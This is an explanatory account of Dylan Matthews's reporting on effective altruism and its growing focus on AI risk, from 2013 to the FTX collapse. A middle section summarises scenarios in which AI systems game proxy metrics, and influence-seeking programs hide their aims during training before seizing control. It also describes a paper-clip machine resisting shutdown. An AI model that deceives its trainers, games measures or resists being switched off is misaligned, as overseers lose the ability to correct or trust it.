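# Dylan Matthews on effective altruism's turn toward AI risk

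## Dylan Matthews and effective altruism before the 2015 conference

Dylan Matthews is an American journalist who has written about effective altruism since 2013. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Its best-known early work helped the world's poorest people, but some of its members cared more about the dangers of artificial intelligence, and their side of the movement grew. In August 2015, after attending EA Global, the movement's main conference series, Matthews warned on the news site Vox that worry about AI was crowding out concern for global poverty. In 2018 he helped found Future Perfect, a Vox section with a viewpoint close to the movement's, and he now works at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds both global health and AI safety. In April 2026 he wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss AI.

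Matthews was sympathetic to effective altruism when he criticised it in 2015. He identifies with the movement and has pledged to give at least 10% of his income to charity. The pledge comes from Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set up in November 2009. Ten years later, more than 4,000 people had signed it, including Matthews, according to a Vox article he wrote that is quoted in GetReligion's *Breaking news* (2019).

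By April 2013 Matthews was a staff reporter at Wonkblog, the Washington Post's policy blog. In early 2014 he left with Ezra Klein, Matthew Yglesias and Melissa Bell to start Vox, which went online that April.

### Nets, cash and expected value

Effective altruists compare causes as well as charities, whereas most donors pick a cause first and then perhaps look for a good charity within it. They use the term "cause area" for a broad problem that donors or workers may choose to address, such as global poverty or the treatment of farm animals. Matt Wage, a finance worker whom Matthews interviewed for The Washington Post in 2013, gave him a stock example of the method. Training a guide dog for one blind American costs about $40,000, which by Wage's figures could cure between 400 and 2,000 people of blindness in poor countries.

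Two former hedge fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell in 2007. The nonprofit uses this kind of arithmetic to rate charities. Its top-rated charity in 2013 was the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. The second was GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor families in Kenya and had two employees at the time. Both suited the method well because researchers had tested free nets in randomised trials and found that they prevent early deaths at very low cost, and there was a growing literature on cash transfers. With cash, donors also don't have to guess what a family needs.

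The gap between these prices and the ones rich countries pay drew many people to effective altruism. *Why Global Poverty?* (jefftk, 2015) compares the two. The US Environmental Protection Agency would require a power plant to spend up to $9.1 million to prevent one death. GiveWell's very rough estimate for nets was $2,300 per life saved, about one four-thousandth of that. The blogger jefftk is Jeff Kaufman, a Google programmer who also appears in Matthews's 2013 article, living with his wife on $10,000 a year.

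That $2,300 is an average over a great many small gambles. Most people who sleep under a donated net would not have died of malaria without it. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that it costs $5 to deliver a net and that one net in 460 prevents a death. A single net then has a 459 in 460 chance of saving nobody and a 1 in 460 chance of saving one life:

(459/460 × 0 lives) + (1/460 × 1 life) = 1/460 of a life

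This is the net's expected value, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The expected value of 460 nets, which cost $2,300, is one life saved.

With hundreds of thousands of nets, luck mostly averages out, so if the trials were sound, the number of deaths prevented will be close to the expected number. Human extinction can happen only once, so nothing averages out, and nobody can run a trial to find its probability. The formula still gives an answer for any probability someone enters, so people who agreed entirely about nets could disagree about AI without either side making an arithmetic mistake.

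### Matthews's early reporting

Matthews came to effective altruism from the policy side. In April 2013 Karnofsky asked him which political causes a donor might usefully fund. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Dylan Matthews on 04/10/13* (2013), he suggested farm subsidies, criminal justice reform and foreign aid, and had less definite ideas about patents and basic research. The one "out-there" idea in the notes was to lobby against restrictions on medical science, such as those on genetically engineering fetuses. The notes don't mention AI, but the conversation was about policy advocacy, so this is weak evidence of what he thought about it. The list does give a fair idea of his interests.

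Seven weeks later the Post published his article "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Its main subject was Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old MIT computer science graduate who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm. Trigg was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. A quantitative analyst at such a firm could make well over $100,000 a year. Donating half of that would save at least 20 lives a year, based on the article's estimate of $2,500 per life saved with nets.

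Trigg and many of his peers traced the idea to the philosopher Peter Singer. In a 1972 essay, Singer described a man who walks past a drowning child to spare his suit, and argued that people who fail to prevent deaths abroad when they could do so at small cost to themselves are in much the same position. William MacAskill, a younger philosopher and a colleague of Ord's, turned this into career advice. He argued for earning to give in *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity*, published that February, and had co-founded 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on ethical careers. MacAskill and Ord told Matthews that earning to give was not the best path for most people, and neither planned to take it himself.

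The article started a debate that GiveWell joined the following month with *Our take on "earning to give"*. In it, the organisation avoided giving career advice on the ground that talents, unlike dollars, differ from person to person.

Matthews came across AI risk while working on his next big piece on the movement, *You have $8 billion* (Matthews, 2015), which profiled the Open Philanthropy Project. The project had grown out of GiveWell and advised the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on giving away most of their fortune. (It has since become Coefficient Giving, Matthews's employer.) Six full-time staff were trying to rank every plausible way of improving the world. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Wringing the most good out of a Facebook fortune*, from December 2015, lists their criteria: how many people a problem affects and how badly, how much money and attention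 it already gets, and the odds of changing anything.

Those tests can favor causes very different from malaria prevention. Matthews wrote in the profile that the answer might be cash for poor Ugandans or bed nets, but it "might mean funding research into how to prevent AI from killing us all". The line appears in the MetaFilter thread *Better charity through research*, where andoatnp (2015) posted the profile on the day it came out. Sixteen minutes later, a commenter joked about an AI fond of paper clips. Others had more serious complaints. One called the supposedly empirical approach "vague, handwavy, and biased" because the staff had little interest in climate change but a good deal in nudging the Federal Reserve to prevent recessions.

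### How AI risk entered the movement

The paper clip example comes from a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, in which people build a very capable machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. The machine has no malice, but it has reason to take matter and energy to make more paper clips, and to disable anyone who might switch it off. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued more generally that a machine that far outperformed humans at nearly everything could be impossible to control, that almost any goal would give it reasons to seek power, and that nobody knew how to specify a goal that would be safe to pursue without limit. AI risk, in this sense, is the risk that very capable AI systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. It is one kind of existential risk, which covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

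The people who worried about this had been involved in the movement from early on. Issa Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism* puts the start of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest group working on the problem, in 2000, seven years before GiveWell. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Nick Beckstead took part in the December 2011 vote in which the leaders of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours chose a name for their joint organisation, and so gave effective altruism its name. In May 2013, the month of Matthews's earning-to-give article, Beckstead submitted a doctoral thesis titled "On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future".

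People inside the movement had also voiced doubts well before Matthews. That summer Peter Hurford wrote three posts explaining why he was sceptical of efforts to reduce existential risk, one of them titled "Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes (And You Should Be Too)".

The wording of the 10% pledge dates the change more exactly. In 2011, according to the versions collected in *GWWC Pledge History* (jefftk, 2023), signers promised their money to whoever could best use it "to fight poverty in developing countries". In the first half of 2014 the aim became helping people in those countries "now and in the years to come", which left a little room for work on existential risk. Between late November 2014 and early January 2015 the pledge dropped its reference to developing countries, and signers now promised to "improve the lives of others". Members argued over this. Some feared it would dilute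 what the group stood for, while others thought a lifelong promise to one cause contradicted the idea of following the evidence. When Matthews went to the conference, the movement's central pledge had been neutral between malaria and AI for about eight months.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Elon Musk announced afterwards that he would give the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute invited researchers to compete for $6 million of it. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* reports that 37 researchers shared $6.5 million in the first round. One of the winning projects, AI Impacts, proposed to study when machines would be able to do almost anything a human can. According to its summary, many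 experts expected this "within a century".

### The money in 2014 and 2015

Musk had promised three times as much money as the whole AI safety field spent in 2015. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts spending at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it by MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and at $3.3 million in 2015.

Spending on AI safety was still small next to donations for global poverty. GiveWell tracked $28.2 million in donations to its recommended charities in 2014, about 16 times what the AI safety field spent. In 2015 the GiveWell total rose to $110.1 million, about 33 times AI safety spending that year. GiveWell counts only gifts that it is confident it influenced, nearly all of them for the poor, while the AI figure covers a whole field, including spending by people with no tie to effective altruism. Grants awarded in 2015 would also show up as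 spending only later. But these differences are far too small to close the gap, which widened over the year in which Matthews wrote his warning. If AI was crowding out global poverty in the summer of 2015, it was doing so in conversation and in people's career plans, but not yet in donations.

Grants made on Open Philanthropy's advice totaled only $6.4 million across all its causes in 2015, but Tuna told the Chronicle that annual giving would eventually peak at hundreds of millions of dollars. Arguments about how to rank causes were partly about where that money would go.

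Kaufman's figures on nets come from a talk he gave at EA Global that summer, in which he also tried to rank AI risk. He granted that very few people worked on it and that it got little money, which usually means an extra donation can go far. But he worried about the lack of feedback. Researchers might decide that a safe AI needs certain properties, work out which theorems would help to secure them, and win praise from mathematicians for proving those theorems. If they had picked the wrong theorems, he argued, "there's no way for us to find out". A charity that hands out nets can at least count malaria cases. He favored working on global poverty. His objection was a good one in 2015, when no systems were anywhere near capable enough to test the theories on.

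### What AI could do in mid-2015

Deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, was already producing striking results. Programs could label photographs and transcribe speech fairly well, and henryaj recalls in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that they had learned to play Atari video games. Companies were testing self-driving cars. No program had yet beaten a professional at the board game Go on even terms; Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first did that in October. No program could hold a sensible conversation on whatever subject a person chose, or write a working program of any length from a description in English. OpenAI was not founded until December, and the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was two years away.

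Anyone who argued in 2015 that machines would overtake humans had to reason from first principles and extrapolate a long way, and Matthews distrusted that kind of reasoning. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he wrote in 2026 that he had thought of himself then as "a grumpy empiricist". He could take self-driving cars seriously because they were already on the road. He knew that some effective altruists worried about AI because the subject had come up in his profile of Open Philanthropy. But when he went to his first EA Global, at Google's campus in Mountain View on July 31, 2015, he still thought of effective altruists as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people".

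## August 2015: the Vox article on AI risk and the replies to it

EA Global ran from July 31 to August 2, 2015, and its headline panel was about AI. Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk discussed machines smarter than people with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Nate Soares, who had just become head of MIRI; and Daniel Dewey, another AI risk researcher. The conference also covered other causes. Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving, spoke just before the panel, and Kaufman argued for focusing on global poverty.

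Matthews recalled in 2026 that he was "really taken aback" by how much people talked about AI. Most of his own conversations that weekend were about it. He talked to Chris Olah, who worked on AI at Google; Amanda Askell, who was writing a philosophy PhD; and Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer at PayPal.

Vox published Matthews's article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, on August 10, 2015. He began by praising GiveWell and the movement's work on factory farming. But several attendees had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" next to AI. He thought the argument for prioritizing AI risk relied on absurdly small probabilities, that safety research might bring the danger closer, that computer scientists had talked each other into funding computer science, and that the focus on AI was pushing poverty aside. He also worried about "meta-charity", groups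 that recruit people and raise money for other groups. He wrote that too much of it produces a movement that is good at growing but not necessarily at helping anyone.

### Bostrom's calculation

The argument Matthews kept hearing starts by comparing how many people have lived with how many could live in the future. About 108 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and everyone born up to 2015 will make up 0.0036% of it. Boing Boing (2015) reprinted his passage with these figures two days later and added a *Terminator* joke.

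Bostrom's figure was far larger. He estimated that if people learn to travel between stars and to run human minds on computers, the future could hold 10^52 lives of 100 years each. He then gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and asked what it would be worth to cut the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. The steps are:

10^52 lives × 1/100 = 10^50 expected lives

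1/10^9 × 1/10^9 × 1/100 = 10^-20, the cut in risk

10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

Bostrom's printed answer was "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10^20 lives, but his own inputs give a total ten billion times larger. Matthews added another error when he paraphrased the result, writing that the cut in risk would save 100 billion *more* lives than preventing the genocide of a billion people, which comes to only about 10^11. None of this affects the argument, since even the smallest of the three totals is far more lives than a malaria charity could save. But Matthews, Boing Boing and at least one of his critics all reprinted Bostrom's sentence without mentioning the missing factor of ten billion, so they can't have had much sense of how large the numbers were.

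Matthews objected that one could defend almost anything this way. Suppose a wizard says that humans will go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. Even if you think the chance that he is right is far below one in a quadrillion, by Matthews's arithmetic the $10 saves an expected 10^32 lives, so you should pay. This is an example of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to oblige you to accept an absurd demand. Ball (2021) recommended Matthews's passage six years later in *My expected value is bigger than yours*.

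### Who was making this argument?

The puzzle Matthews credited to Bostrom came from MIRI, the charity he used as his example, and MIRI's researchers regarded its reasoning as a mistake to avoid. Ryan Carey (2015) pointed out in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had posed it as an unsolved problem. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism*, published later that month, quotes Yudkowsky as saying in 2013, "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning". MIRI held that a catastrophe was likely if nobody worked to prevent it. Its staff would have moved to other urgent research if they had thought the risk very unlikely.

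Part of the confusion came from the panel, where Bostrom had said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference on AI risk. Matthews and others took him to mean that the danger itself was unlikely. Bostrom told MIRI that he had meant the chance that any one member of the audience would save the world. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign. Robert Wiblin, another speaker at the conference, had already put numbers on that comparison, and Carey quoted them. A volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, yet people don't call volunteering a Pascal's mugging.

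Matthews, however, had attributed this argument to people at the conference, not to MIRI, and a commenter under Carey's post who had also attended reported the same experience. Another reply in that thread granted that if such arguments were annoying people even at EA Global, those making them should probably stop. So Matthews had refuted an argument that attendees were making, but not the one the researchers relied on.

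### Made-up numbers

Matthews's second objection to the arithmetic was that people had invented the probabilities. Giving MIRI $1,000 might cut the risk of extinction by 10^-17, which would make it a brilliant donation, or by 10^-66, which would make it worthless. Matthews wrote that nobody understood the risks well enough to tell which. (Scott Alexander got these exponents by counting Matthews's zeros; Carey gave them as 10^-15 and 10^-50.)

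Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, replied two days after the article appeared. Matthews later called him the most persuasive of his critics. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Alexander (2015) argued that nobody should ever use a number like 10^-66, which Matthews had treated as a reasonable guess at the probability that a donation would help. To show how small it is, Alexander imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. A tornado lifts him into the air, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. His body ends up under a newspaper reporting that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that he has won the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander multiplied rough odds for each event and got 10^-65, which is ten times larger than 10^-66.

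The joke makes a serious point, which a little arithmetic brings out. Suppose you can't choose between Matthews's two figures and give each even odds. The expected cut in risk is

(1/2 × 10^-17) + (1/2 × 10^-66) ≈ 5 × 10^-18

The smaller figure adds almost nothing to the result, and multiplying that result by 10^52 lives still gives 5 × 10^34. Someone who accepts expected value and counts all those future people therefore can't avoid the conclusion by being unsure how tiny the chance is.

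Carey reached a similar verdict with a different argument. Matthews had spent about a paragraph on his actual doubts about AI: it might be impossible, intelligence might not be enough to give a machine dominion over people, machines might stay tools without goals of their own, and nobody knew how to define a "friendly" one. Carey answered each. He replied, for instance, that the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2035 and 2050, and that a very powerful tool would still let one person dominate everyone else. His main complaint was that doubts of this sort are reasons for uncertainty, and an uncertain person should give a probability nearer 50% than 10^-15. The 50% figure is generous, because if the case needs four separate things to be true and each has a 50% chance, the combined chance is 1 in 16, though that is still far higher than 10^-15.

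Matthews had defenders in the comments. One argued that his two figures were only examples, and that he meant any minute chance was as reasonable as any other and that, given how badly people had predicted technology, all current donations might achieve next to nothing. A second commenter asked for evidence that anyone had a credible chance of changing the outcome. Someone replied with a list of theoretical results, millions of dollars from "eccentric billionaires", a popular book and meetings with governments, and conceded that none of these yet showed how to build a friendly AI. Even Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI until June, wrote on his blog that he didn't "really agree" with Alexander's post, but he gave no reason.

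Much of this debate depends on whether future people count. Carey argued that even if each of the next dozen generations matters only 10% as much as ours, together they outweigh us. But in a Boing Boing discussion thread, *Effective Altruism bogged down in semantic games*, a researcher on AI risk rejected the argument from the number of future people as a value judgement, and still put AI first because it seemed the disaster most likely to kill everyone.

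This comparison leaves out future people and counts only the roughly 7 billion alive in 2015. At GiveWell's $2,300 per life, $1,000 spent on nets saves about 0.43 lives, so $1,000 spent on AI safety would do as much good if it cut the risk of everyone dying by about 1 in 16 billion. If every dollar did equal good, the $3.3 million the field spent that year would have had to cut the risk by about 1 in 5 million to match the nets.

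That number isn't Pascalian, and plenty of sensible people would have found it believable, but nobody in 2015 could show that it was true. Alexander defended invented figures with an example from 80,000 Hours, which estimated that a doctor adds 4 years of healthy life each year by treating patients and could add 300 by giving away 10% of a $150,000 salary. The first estimate could be fifty times too low and donating would still add more. An estimate of how much MIRI's theorems would improve human survival could easily have been wrong by a larger factor, in either direction. The replies refuted Matthews's wizard argument, but his complaint that the numbers were made up still held, at least against anyone who cared mainly about people already alive.

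### Could safety research make things worse?

The calculation also assumes that the money does no harm. If a donation might raise the risk of extinction as well as lower it, the two effects could cancel out, or the expected harm could exceed the expected benefit, in which case a larger future would make the net loss larger. Matthews raised this possibility in one sentence, saying he found it hard to think of ways to tackle the problem other than more AI research, which "might increase the likelihood of the very apocalypse this camp frets over".

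Carey replied that much of the work was not AI research but briefing politicians, rallying researchers and forecasting when the technology would arrive. The technical work had for years aimed mainly to speed up safety relative to raw capability. Russell had recently argued for more research on how machines could learn what people want by observing them, and less fine-tuning of deep neural networks. Carey thought it would be odd if every one of these projects raised the risk.

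It would be odd for every project to backfire, but Matthews needed only the total effect to be harmful, and Carey's list didn't rule that out. Telling talented and wealthy people that AI could become the most powerful technology in history might make some of them cautious and others keen to build it first. Carey mentioned that Yudkowsky had originally wanted to build AI. In December, Musk, who had recently attended two conferences on the dangers of AI, helped to found OpenAI. Matthews gave his claim about harm very little space in the article, but it held up better against the replies than his argument about probabilities did.

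### Computer scientists saving the world with computer science

Matthews annoyed people most with a line about motive. "At the risk of overgeneralizing," he wrote, computer science majors had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. He tied this to the makeup of the movement, which he described as "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and he thought its blind spots reflected that makeup.

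Wiblin answered a few months later that the history was wrong. The first people to worry about AI were more often mathematicians, philosophers and people who worked across several fields (he had been studying genetics and economics himself), and computer scientists had been slower to accept the concern. He added that the belief was not flattering, since many who accepted it thought they had no useful skills to offer and became anxious or despondent. Almost everyone he knew who now worried most about AI had previously expected to do a lot of good in another cause.

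Carey noted that Bostrom was a philosopher, that Russell was an AI professor who had come to take the problem seriously during a sabbatical, and that Yudkowsky had to give up a plan he was attached to. Carey also complained that critics would call people who worried about AI uninformed if they weren't computer scientists and self-serving if they were. Wiblin similarly argued that the warnings would hardly have been more convincing if they had come from chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors, who had no vested interest. He added that physicists were well placed to see the danger of nuclear weapons early, and that it would have been strange to discount their warnings because of their profession.

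These replies are right that questioning people's motives does not rebut their argument. Matthews's remark could show at most that the movement should check its reasoning with outsiders, which is good advice for any small group of similar people who agree with each other. Alexander noted that a critic could make the same attack on animal welfare, a cause Matthews cared deeply about, by asking why mostly white, male effective altruists were fretting over chickens while families struggled on the minimum wage.

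The replies, though, mostly did not challenge the passage's description of who was in the room. In *Effective Altruism is a Big Tent* (2015), Sebastian Farquhar and Michelle Hutchinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said that the movement had members around the world and across the political spectrum. They agreed that its diversity could improve, and said the centre had a full-time employee working on inclusion. They also admitted there was "some truth" in Matthews's charge that effective altruists were self-congratulatory.

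### Was AI displacing poverty?

Matthews wrote that the movement had begun with global poverty and was now "becoming more and more about" AI. Alexander (2015) tested this in a second post, *Figure/Ground Illusions*, starting with a survey of 813 effective altruists. Of these, 211 had given to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI, even though the survey had circulated mainly on sites whose readers worried about AI. Respondents ranked poverty first among ten areas of concern. AI came fifth, other existential risks seventh, and the rest of the far future last.

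Alexander then went through the conference programme. Of about thirty events, one was explicitly about AI and two more were about existential risk in general. The sister conference in Melbourne had only one item on either subject, and one on Christianity. He estimated that the world gave about $50 billion a year to fight poverty and less than $5 million to AI risk. Someone who told you to give to AI risk was therefore asking for it to get more than one ten-thousandth of the total. Alexander suspected that people used to seeing AI ignored elsewhere mistook equal treatment for dominance.

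Alexander had not been at the conference, and a programme is a poor guide to what people talked about between sessions. AI could have dominated the weekend, as Matthews said, while taking up a tenth of the schedule, as Alexander said. A commenter called Jiro made a more serious objection, that "taking over" describes a process and a survey from a single year can't show whether a share is rising. Alexander replied that AI's share had probably fallen since 2010, when the movement was smaller and many of its members came from the online forum where Yudkowsky wrote, though he admitted that this was only an impression. Carl Shulman, also in the thread, thought there had been some shift, since Open Philanthropy had just put $1 million into the Future of Life Institute's AI grants and more people interested in AI were perhaps coming to events. But he noted that Open Philanthropy had given tens of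 millions to poverty charities in the same period, including $25 million to GiveDirectly the week before.

Farquhar and Hutchinson also described the people focused on AI as a minority, and listed four organisations that still concentrated on poor countries, including GiveWell and Giving What We Can. They disowned the remark about rounding errors, writing that dismissing the suffering of the poor "is not defensible".

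In *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), Kaufman repeated that he thought the advocates of AI risk were wrong, though not obviously so. But he argued that most people who discover effective altruism start to give much more than before, and that they would probably have spent the money on themselves otherwise. He granted that some donors had switched from Oxfam to MIRI, but thought that far more had joined the movement and sharply increased their giving to poverty charities, though he offered no figures. His argument also fits small donors better than Open Philanthropy, which had a fortune to divide among causes and could in principle give the same dollar to AI risk or poverty.

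The donation figures for 2015 did not support Matthews, but he had better reason to worry about where the movement was heading. He had personally heard people dismiss poverty, and a donor with billions still to give away had begun to take an interest in AI.

### The rules for journalists

Anything an attendee said to Matthews that weekend was on the record. By his account, the organisers changed this for every later conference because of what he had done. The attendee guide from EA Global (2022), for a San Francisco event with about 1,500 people, said that a few journalists would be present, but that informal conversations were off the record by default and reporters could quote people only from interviews they had requested. It advised attendees to prepare before giving interviews and not to speak on behalf of the whole movement.

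The organisers did not shut critics out altogether. When members debated in 2023 whether to admit journalists who might write unkindly about them, *Some post-EAG thoughts on journalists* used Matthews as a test case. It called him "straightforwardly an EA" and said it would be deeply concerning if the conference excluded him for criticising it.

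## 2018 to 2025: AI risk and effective altruism in his Vox coverage

Matthews stayed close to effective altruism after criticising it. At the 2015 conference he had met Josh Morrison, a former lawyer who had donated a kidney to a stranger, and Morrison later walked him through doing the same. In 2018, at EA Global in San Francisco, Matthews told people that the Rockefeller Foundation had given Vox a grant for a new section. Kelsey Piper heard about it there, as she recalled in *Future Perfect*, a 2019 talk. She became one of the section's first writers.

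### Future Perfect

The section opened on October 15, 2018. According to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), Matthews led it with Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor. It had a twice-weekly newsletter and a weekly podcast, which Matthews hosted at first. He said it would cover important subjects that traditional news sections neglected, such as animal welfare. The first day's pieces included an interview with Bill Gates, an analysis of ways out of extreme poverty, and an article on epidemics by the official who had run Barack Obama's response to Ebola.

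Rockefeller paid $380,000 for the first 14 months. The foundation gave "very little editorial direction", according to 80,000 Hours' *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*. Later donors included the hedge fund manager James McClave, his BEMC Foundation, and Animal Charity Evaluators. The staff grew from four people in late 2021 to nine by August 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future Perfect*.

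Matthews was the head writer, but AI was not his main subject. His author note at Mother Jones lists global health, pandemics, poverty, economic policy and philanthropy as his particular interests. Piper wrote much of the section's AI coverage. Matthews wrote about AI less often, so each of his articles on it is stronger evidence of what he thought.

### How AI could go wrong

In 2015 Matthews spent about a paragraph on whether AI could be dangerous at all. In 2019 he wrote an article on how a catastrophe might happen, "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." He based it on *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, which described two ways people could lose control.

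One scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", starts with measurement. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps whatever scores best, so it works much better on goals that people can score quickly than on other goals. Police, for example, can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. As AI takes over more of the work, it finds more ways to improve the reported number, which becomes a worse measure of actual crime. For a while people notice and fix the measures. Eventually this becomes too complicated for them, so they hand it to machine learning too, which needs a measure of its own. Companies keep making profits and citizens keep saying that they feel safe, while people gradually lose the ability to steer their society.

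The other scenario, "going out with a bang", starts with how training selects programs. A program that sought influence for its own sake would score well in training, because doing well is a good way to be given influence. Its trainers would have trouble telling it apart from a program that simply did its job. Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. It could be common, because many different goals would lead a program to seek influence. But training changes programs gradually, and might give them roughly the right goals before they were sophisticated enough to pretend. Any influence-seekers that survived would behave well until society depended on AI so heavily that it could not recover from many systems failing together. Then a war or serious cyberattack might start a chain of failures, and the influence-seekers would have more to gain from taking control than from cooperating.

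Matthews described the first of these fairly well but misunderstood the second. He took "influence" to mean persuasion and warned of machines that are extremely good at persuading people. Christiano meant control over resources of any kind, and gave control of the military as a central example. When a reader pointed out the mistake, Christiano agreed and added that this half of his account "really is more like Terminator", so Matthews's headline was wrong about that half.

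The error came up again in March 2022 in skluug's *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. skluug added that Matthews had also got the film wrong by writing that people built Skynet, its AI, to slaughter other people. In the film, Skynet attacks humanity because it sees people as a threat. Matthews replied that he hadn't seen *Terminator* in a while and would be clearer about "influence" in future.

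Despite its mistakes, the article presented a much stronger argument than the one Matthews had attacked in 2015. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on 10^52 future people or a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. Christiano thought people would probably avoid a catastrophe, but he considered the danger realistic and thought it could arise from ordinary companies and governments using AI. Because Matthews was explaining someone else's theory, the article is not good evidence that he had come to believe it.

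### "I think, in retrospect, I was wrong"

*How effective altruism went from a niche movement to a billion-dollar force*, published in August 2022, opens with a contrast between the movement's finances in 2015 and 2021. When Matthews agreed to speak on a panel at the 2015 conference, he asked the organisers to pay for his flight and hotel. They told him they were short of cash, and he felt terrible for having asked. In 2021 Bankman-Fried's foundation offered to bring 10 to 25 effective altruists to the Bahamas, where his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had its headquarters. It would pay for their travel and up to six months of housing, and give them $10,000 each.

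Matthews estimated the money behind the movement at about $26.6 billion, combining the fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna ($13.8 billion) and Bankman-Fried ($12.8 billion, about half of what he had been worth in March). Ordinary donors mattered much less than before. Jeff Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away $400,000 in 2021, more than half their income. Open Philanthropy gave more than $440 million that year, as much as 1,100 such couples would have given. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to work on detecting new pandemics in wastewater, partly because donations like his had become less important.

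Much of the new money went to longtermist causes. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Matthews used the comparison of past and future people that he had heard in 2015, but with a more modest estimate by the economist Max Roser, who assumed that the population settles at 11 billion, that people live to 88 on average, and that humanity lasts another 800,000 years:

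11 billion people ÷ 88 years ≈ 125 million births a year

125 million × 800,000 years = 100 trillion people

On these assumptions, 99.9% of all the people who will ever live have not been born yet. Matthews added a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would also destroy humanity's entire future. Roser's total is smaller than Bostrom's by a factor of 10^38, but still large enough to support the same argument for someone who counts future people equally.

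Open Philanthropy had given over $480 million to longtermist causes since 2015. The FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had started in February 2022, gave $132 million in roughly its first four months, nearly six times Open Philanthropy's average rate. But GiveWell directed more than $518 million to its top health charities in 2021 alone. Longtermist causes still received less money than global health, although the Future Fund was closing the gap quickly.

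Matthews then took back his 2015 view on AI. He wrote that he had been wrong "for a silly reason": he had found the idea of superintelligent AI ridiculous and thought its believers had read too much science fiction. He changed his mind because "the pace of improvement in AI has gotten too rapid to ignore", and he mentioned the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as major steps forward. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2059, within his expected lifetime.

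This is the earliest clear statement in his Vox work that he had changed his mind. It came more than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and more than three and a half years before he wrote *The AI people have been right a lot*. It also changes how the 2015 debate looks, since most of his original argument and most of the replies were about tiny probabilities and computer scientists' motives. If he had really been dismissing AI risk because it sounded absurd, correct arithmetic was unlikely to change his mind, but better AI systems were likely to.

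He kept one of his old objections but now had a much better example of it. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in the hope of making its work safer. Matthews thought the grant might have done so or might have sped up the arrival of dangerous systems, and that nobody knew which. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that an action has a reasonable chance of making things worse as well as better. Partly for this reason, he still gave nothing to AI safety. He wrote that with bed nets, he could be sure he was helping.

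The OpenAI grant is a strong example because it funded a company that was building advanced AI. The worry applies less to grants for briefing politicians or testing existing models. So Matthews had a good reason to be careful about which AI projects to support, but a weaker one for supporting none of them.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX, which investors had valued at $32 billion, went bankrupt in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had secretly moved customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, and FTX could not repay them. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Matthews had expected him to give billions to good causes, and for weeks was too angry and depressed to write much about the collapse. In December he published *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022).

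Many critics blamed earning to give, which Matthews had introduced to a wide audience in 2013. William MacAskill had suggested it to Bankman-Fried, then a student planning to work on animal welfare. Matthews still defended the ordinary version, arguing that a trader who joins an existing firm mostly does what someone else would have done in the job, and gives away money that the other person would have spent. Bankman-Fried, by contrast, founded companies that took enormous risks that would not have existed without him.

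Matthews put more of the blame on a willingness to follow expected value wherever it led. The economist Tyler Cowen had once asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so expected value always favors another round. After ten rounds the sum looks like this:

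Chance that anything is left: 0.51^10 ≈ 1 in 840

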